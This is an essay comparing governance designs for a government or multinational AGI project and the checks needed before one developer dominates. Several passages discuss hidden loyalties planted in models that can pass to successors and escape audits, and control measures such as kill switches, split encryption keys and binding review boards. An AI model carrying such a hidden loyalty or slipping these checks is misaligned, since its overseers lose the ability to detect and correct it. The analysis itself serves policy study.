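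### The arguments over a single project

Governments could also create a single developer deliberately. Some American officials have proposed a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at essentially all economically useful work. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that Western countries should not combine their AGI development in one project.

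Their main reason is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing labs try to sell better models sooner and for less money, which gives the public access to them. A single project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers. It could also work more closely with the US government than several labs could, because the president has limited time to divide among them. The project would gain other government resources too, and it and the government would become less independent of each other. Fewer outside experts would examine its models, so someone could more easily hide a loyalty in them.

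Hadshar and Davidson accept that the project's founders could impose checks, such as bans on political lobbying or investing in media companies. But these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the founders could also drop them. A lab with competitors, by contrast, loses its customers if it stops serving them. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its own checks once it was powerful.

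Supporters of a single project expect it to end the race among Western labs and to be more secure, with fewer systems to defend and more government help. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that a monopoly would let its managers slow down, and that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The managers could also develop helpful uses before dangerous ones. Inspectors would have only one set of training runs to watch, and Congress would know whom to call to testify.

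Each of these benefits has a limit. A single project would be a more attractive target for spies and, if large enough, might have more staff and buildings to protect than several labs combined. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the project's models, which could worsen the race between the two countries even if the race among American labs ended. Competition can also encourage safety, since labs publish research and scrutinise one another's models to look more responsible. *The Digital Gorilla* adds that too much central control can create a single point of failure, where one mistake affects everyone.

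The argument from visibility seems the weakest, because an inspector with only one developer to watch has nothing to compare it with. The arguments from security and racing are stronger, but a government could get some of each benefit by setting strict security standards for several labs and requiring approval for the largest training runs. Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion therefore seems right, though it is tentative. They call their work a rough research note and say the conclusion would be wrong if governments could secure one project but not several, or if regulation failed to slow the race.

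They also do not accept that a single project is inevitable. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, a second lab could enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. For example, if training cost each lab $100 billion and total revenue were $250 billion, each would receive $125 billion. This assumes that the second lab can catch up, which it may not be able to do if the leader's models are already improving their own successors.

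### A government project with a binding board

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed plan for a safe American project, but takes no position on whether the government should start one. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computation by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders. The intelligence agencies have had a similar system since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

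Any technical employee could stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping the run stopped. Employees could take less urgent concerns to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

A board of technical experts would make the final decision on whether to resume. It would also vote before a model began training, after the main stage of training, before the project used the model internally and before the model gained access to new systems. Each approval would need a supermajority. A special inspector general would examine whether the safety methods worked, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

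These rules would improve the project's own decisions, especially when an engineer noticed a danger the leadership had missed. They would do much less to stop a president who wanted to misuse the project. Congress would have to give the board its powers by statute, and the courts would have to enforce them. Hastings-Woodhouse published the plan nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and it is unclear whether a president could now dismiss board members who voted against him. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risks of concentrated power deserve serious attention but leaves them outside the plan.

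### A project that only trains models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. It would share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers could choose between suppliers, and the project would have no products of its own to favour.

This is a form of structural separation, so a regulator would have to enforce it by ensuring that every qualified company got access at the same time and on the same terms. The regulator would also have to decide how far the released models could lag behind the project's best. If they lagged by a year, the companies would compete with one another while the project kept a large capability lead.

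The greatest difficulty is internal use. A project that sold nothing could still use its best model to hack computers, plan political campaigns or build a better model. Inspectors would therefore have to watch how the project used its computing power and allow only training and testing. Since the companies would all adapt the same original model, a hidden loyalty in it could also reach every customer through products that appeared to compete.

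### A project that several countries govern

*An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more companies and forbid frontier training elsewhere without the project's approval. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

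The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The second condition is important because votes follow ownership, and companies that buy shares get no votes. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent, which is enough to meet the first condition alone. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, and the lack of a condition about founders would be a serious omission.

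Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, could split a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six would recover it but any five would reveal nothing. In a simple version with two pieces, each piece is a point on a straight line, and both are needed to determine the line because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

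Dividing the key protects a stored model better than one in use, because a computer must decrypt the model to run it. Half the computers would still be in the United States, where the government could seize them and try to disable the switches. The founders also have power over the supply chain, since the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips. This would have less effect if the project already had enough chips for the next few years.

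| Design | Main check inside the project | What outside institutions must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project with a binding board | Staff can pause training, and the board must approve each stage | Congress must grant the powers, and courts must enforce them | The president directs everyone except perhaps the board |
| Training-only project | The project sells nothing | A regulator must ensure equal access and police internal use | The project keeps the best model |
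| Multinational project | Shared votes, off switches and divided models | Other governments must pay for it and be willing to oppose Washington | Half the computing power is in one country |

The multinational design is the only one that gives a veto to people whom no single government can dismiss. It is also the hardest to achieve, because the United States would have to share control of a technology in which it leads. Its author thinks Washington might agree in return for money, foreign engineers and a secure supply of chips, but has since become more hesitant about the idea. AI may speed up its own development less than the author expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make companies build controllable systems.

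### How the private and state cases differ

| Premise | Private lab | State project |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can see | The government can demand records and send inspectors | The government can classify the records |
| It can understand | Officials can hire experts from outside the lab | The best experts may all work for the project |
| It can act in time | Officials can issue an emergency order within a day | The same president may run the project and issue the order |
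| Sanctions are credible | The government can take over the lab | The legislature can cut the budget, if it is willing to lose the model |
| The developer obeys | The government has police and soldiers | The police and soldiers answer to the government that owns the project |

*AGI and World Government* argues that the main restraint on a state project would come from other countries. They could threaten war or refuse to supply essential chipmaking parts unless they got access to the project's models. Such threats might work, but they are a dangerous substitute for a domestic regulator, and a country without an army or a chip industry could not make them.

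The same work nevertheless argues that a government project is better than a private one if the winner might end up governing the world. Company boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore them. A democratic government has a better claim to such power and more experience of sharing it. The work also predicts that the government will eventually intervene in a private lab, perhaps in a hurry and without consulting other countries.

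That is a good reason to prepare for intervention, but a weak one for starting with state ownership. As long as the government is stronger than a private lab, it can inspect the lab, fine it or take it over. If the government owns the lab, only the courts and legislature can check it domestically, and only if it chooses to obey them. The choice is much harder if the lab is about to become stronger than the government, because the government might then have only one chance to take control.

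### What has to exist before the lead opens

Some checks can be introduced after a developer becomes dominant. For example, if a sole developer overcharges hospitals, a legislature can then regulate its prices and perhaps order refunds. Other checks work only if they are in place while the developer still has rivals and the government can still manage without it.

The most urgent measure is a second supplier for essential public services. Governments could require hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces to keep their software compatible with at least two developers' models, and to test switching between them every year. The reserve model need not be as good as the main one. In the hypothetical suspension above, having a reserve reduced the state's cost by $24 billion. The state could therefore spend up to $2.4 billion a year on it for ten years and still break even if one such suspension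 occurred in that time.

Legislators could also limit how far ahead the leader gets. Hadshar and Davidson propose requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models near its best, and to sell competitors the trained parameters of models that used less than a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a lab's effective computation grew twelvefold a year, a tenfold gap would be about 11 months of progress. The rule would also spread powerful models to more companies, which might make them easier for thieves or hostile governments to steal, so it depends on strong security at the competitors too.

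Inspectors need access early because models increasingly help to build their successors. If someone gives one model a hidden loyalty, it could pass that loyalty on to the next, and later audits might find no clean version for comparison. The power to stop a new model, including one that the lab uses only internally, must also exist before anyone relies on it. Rules requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders must be in place before a leader controls an obedient system, because that leader would then have no reason to accept them.

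The White House accord meets few of these needs. Its signatories have promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The auditors might notice a hidden loyalty if asked to look for one. But a lab that no longer feared its competitors or the government could ignore the voluntary accord and dismiss the auditors.

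The new Congress could do more. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" may win enough votes to override a veto, which takes 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against the president. Wiblin also suggests adding AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A requirement for the armed forces to keep a second AI supplier would fit easily into the annual defence bill and would not need a new regulator.
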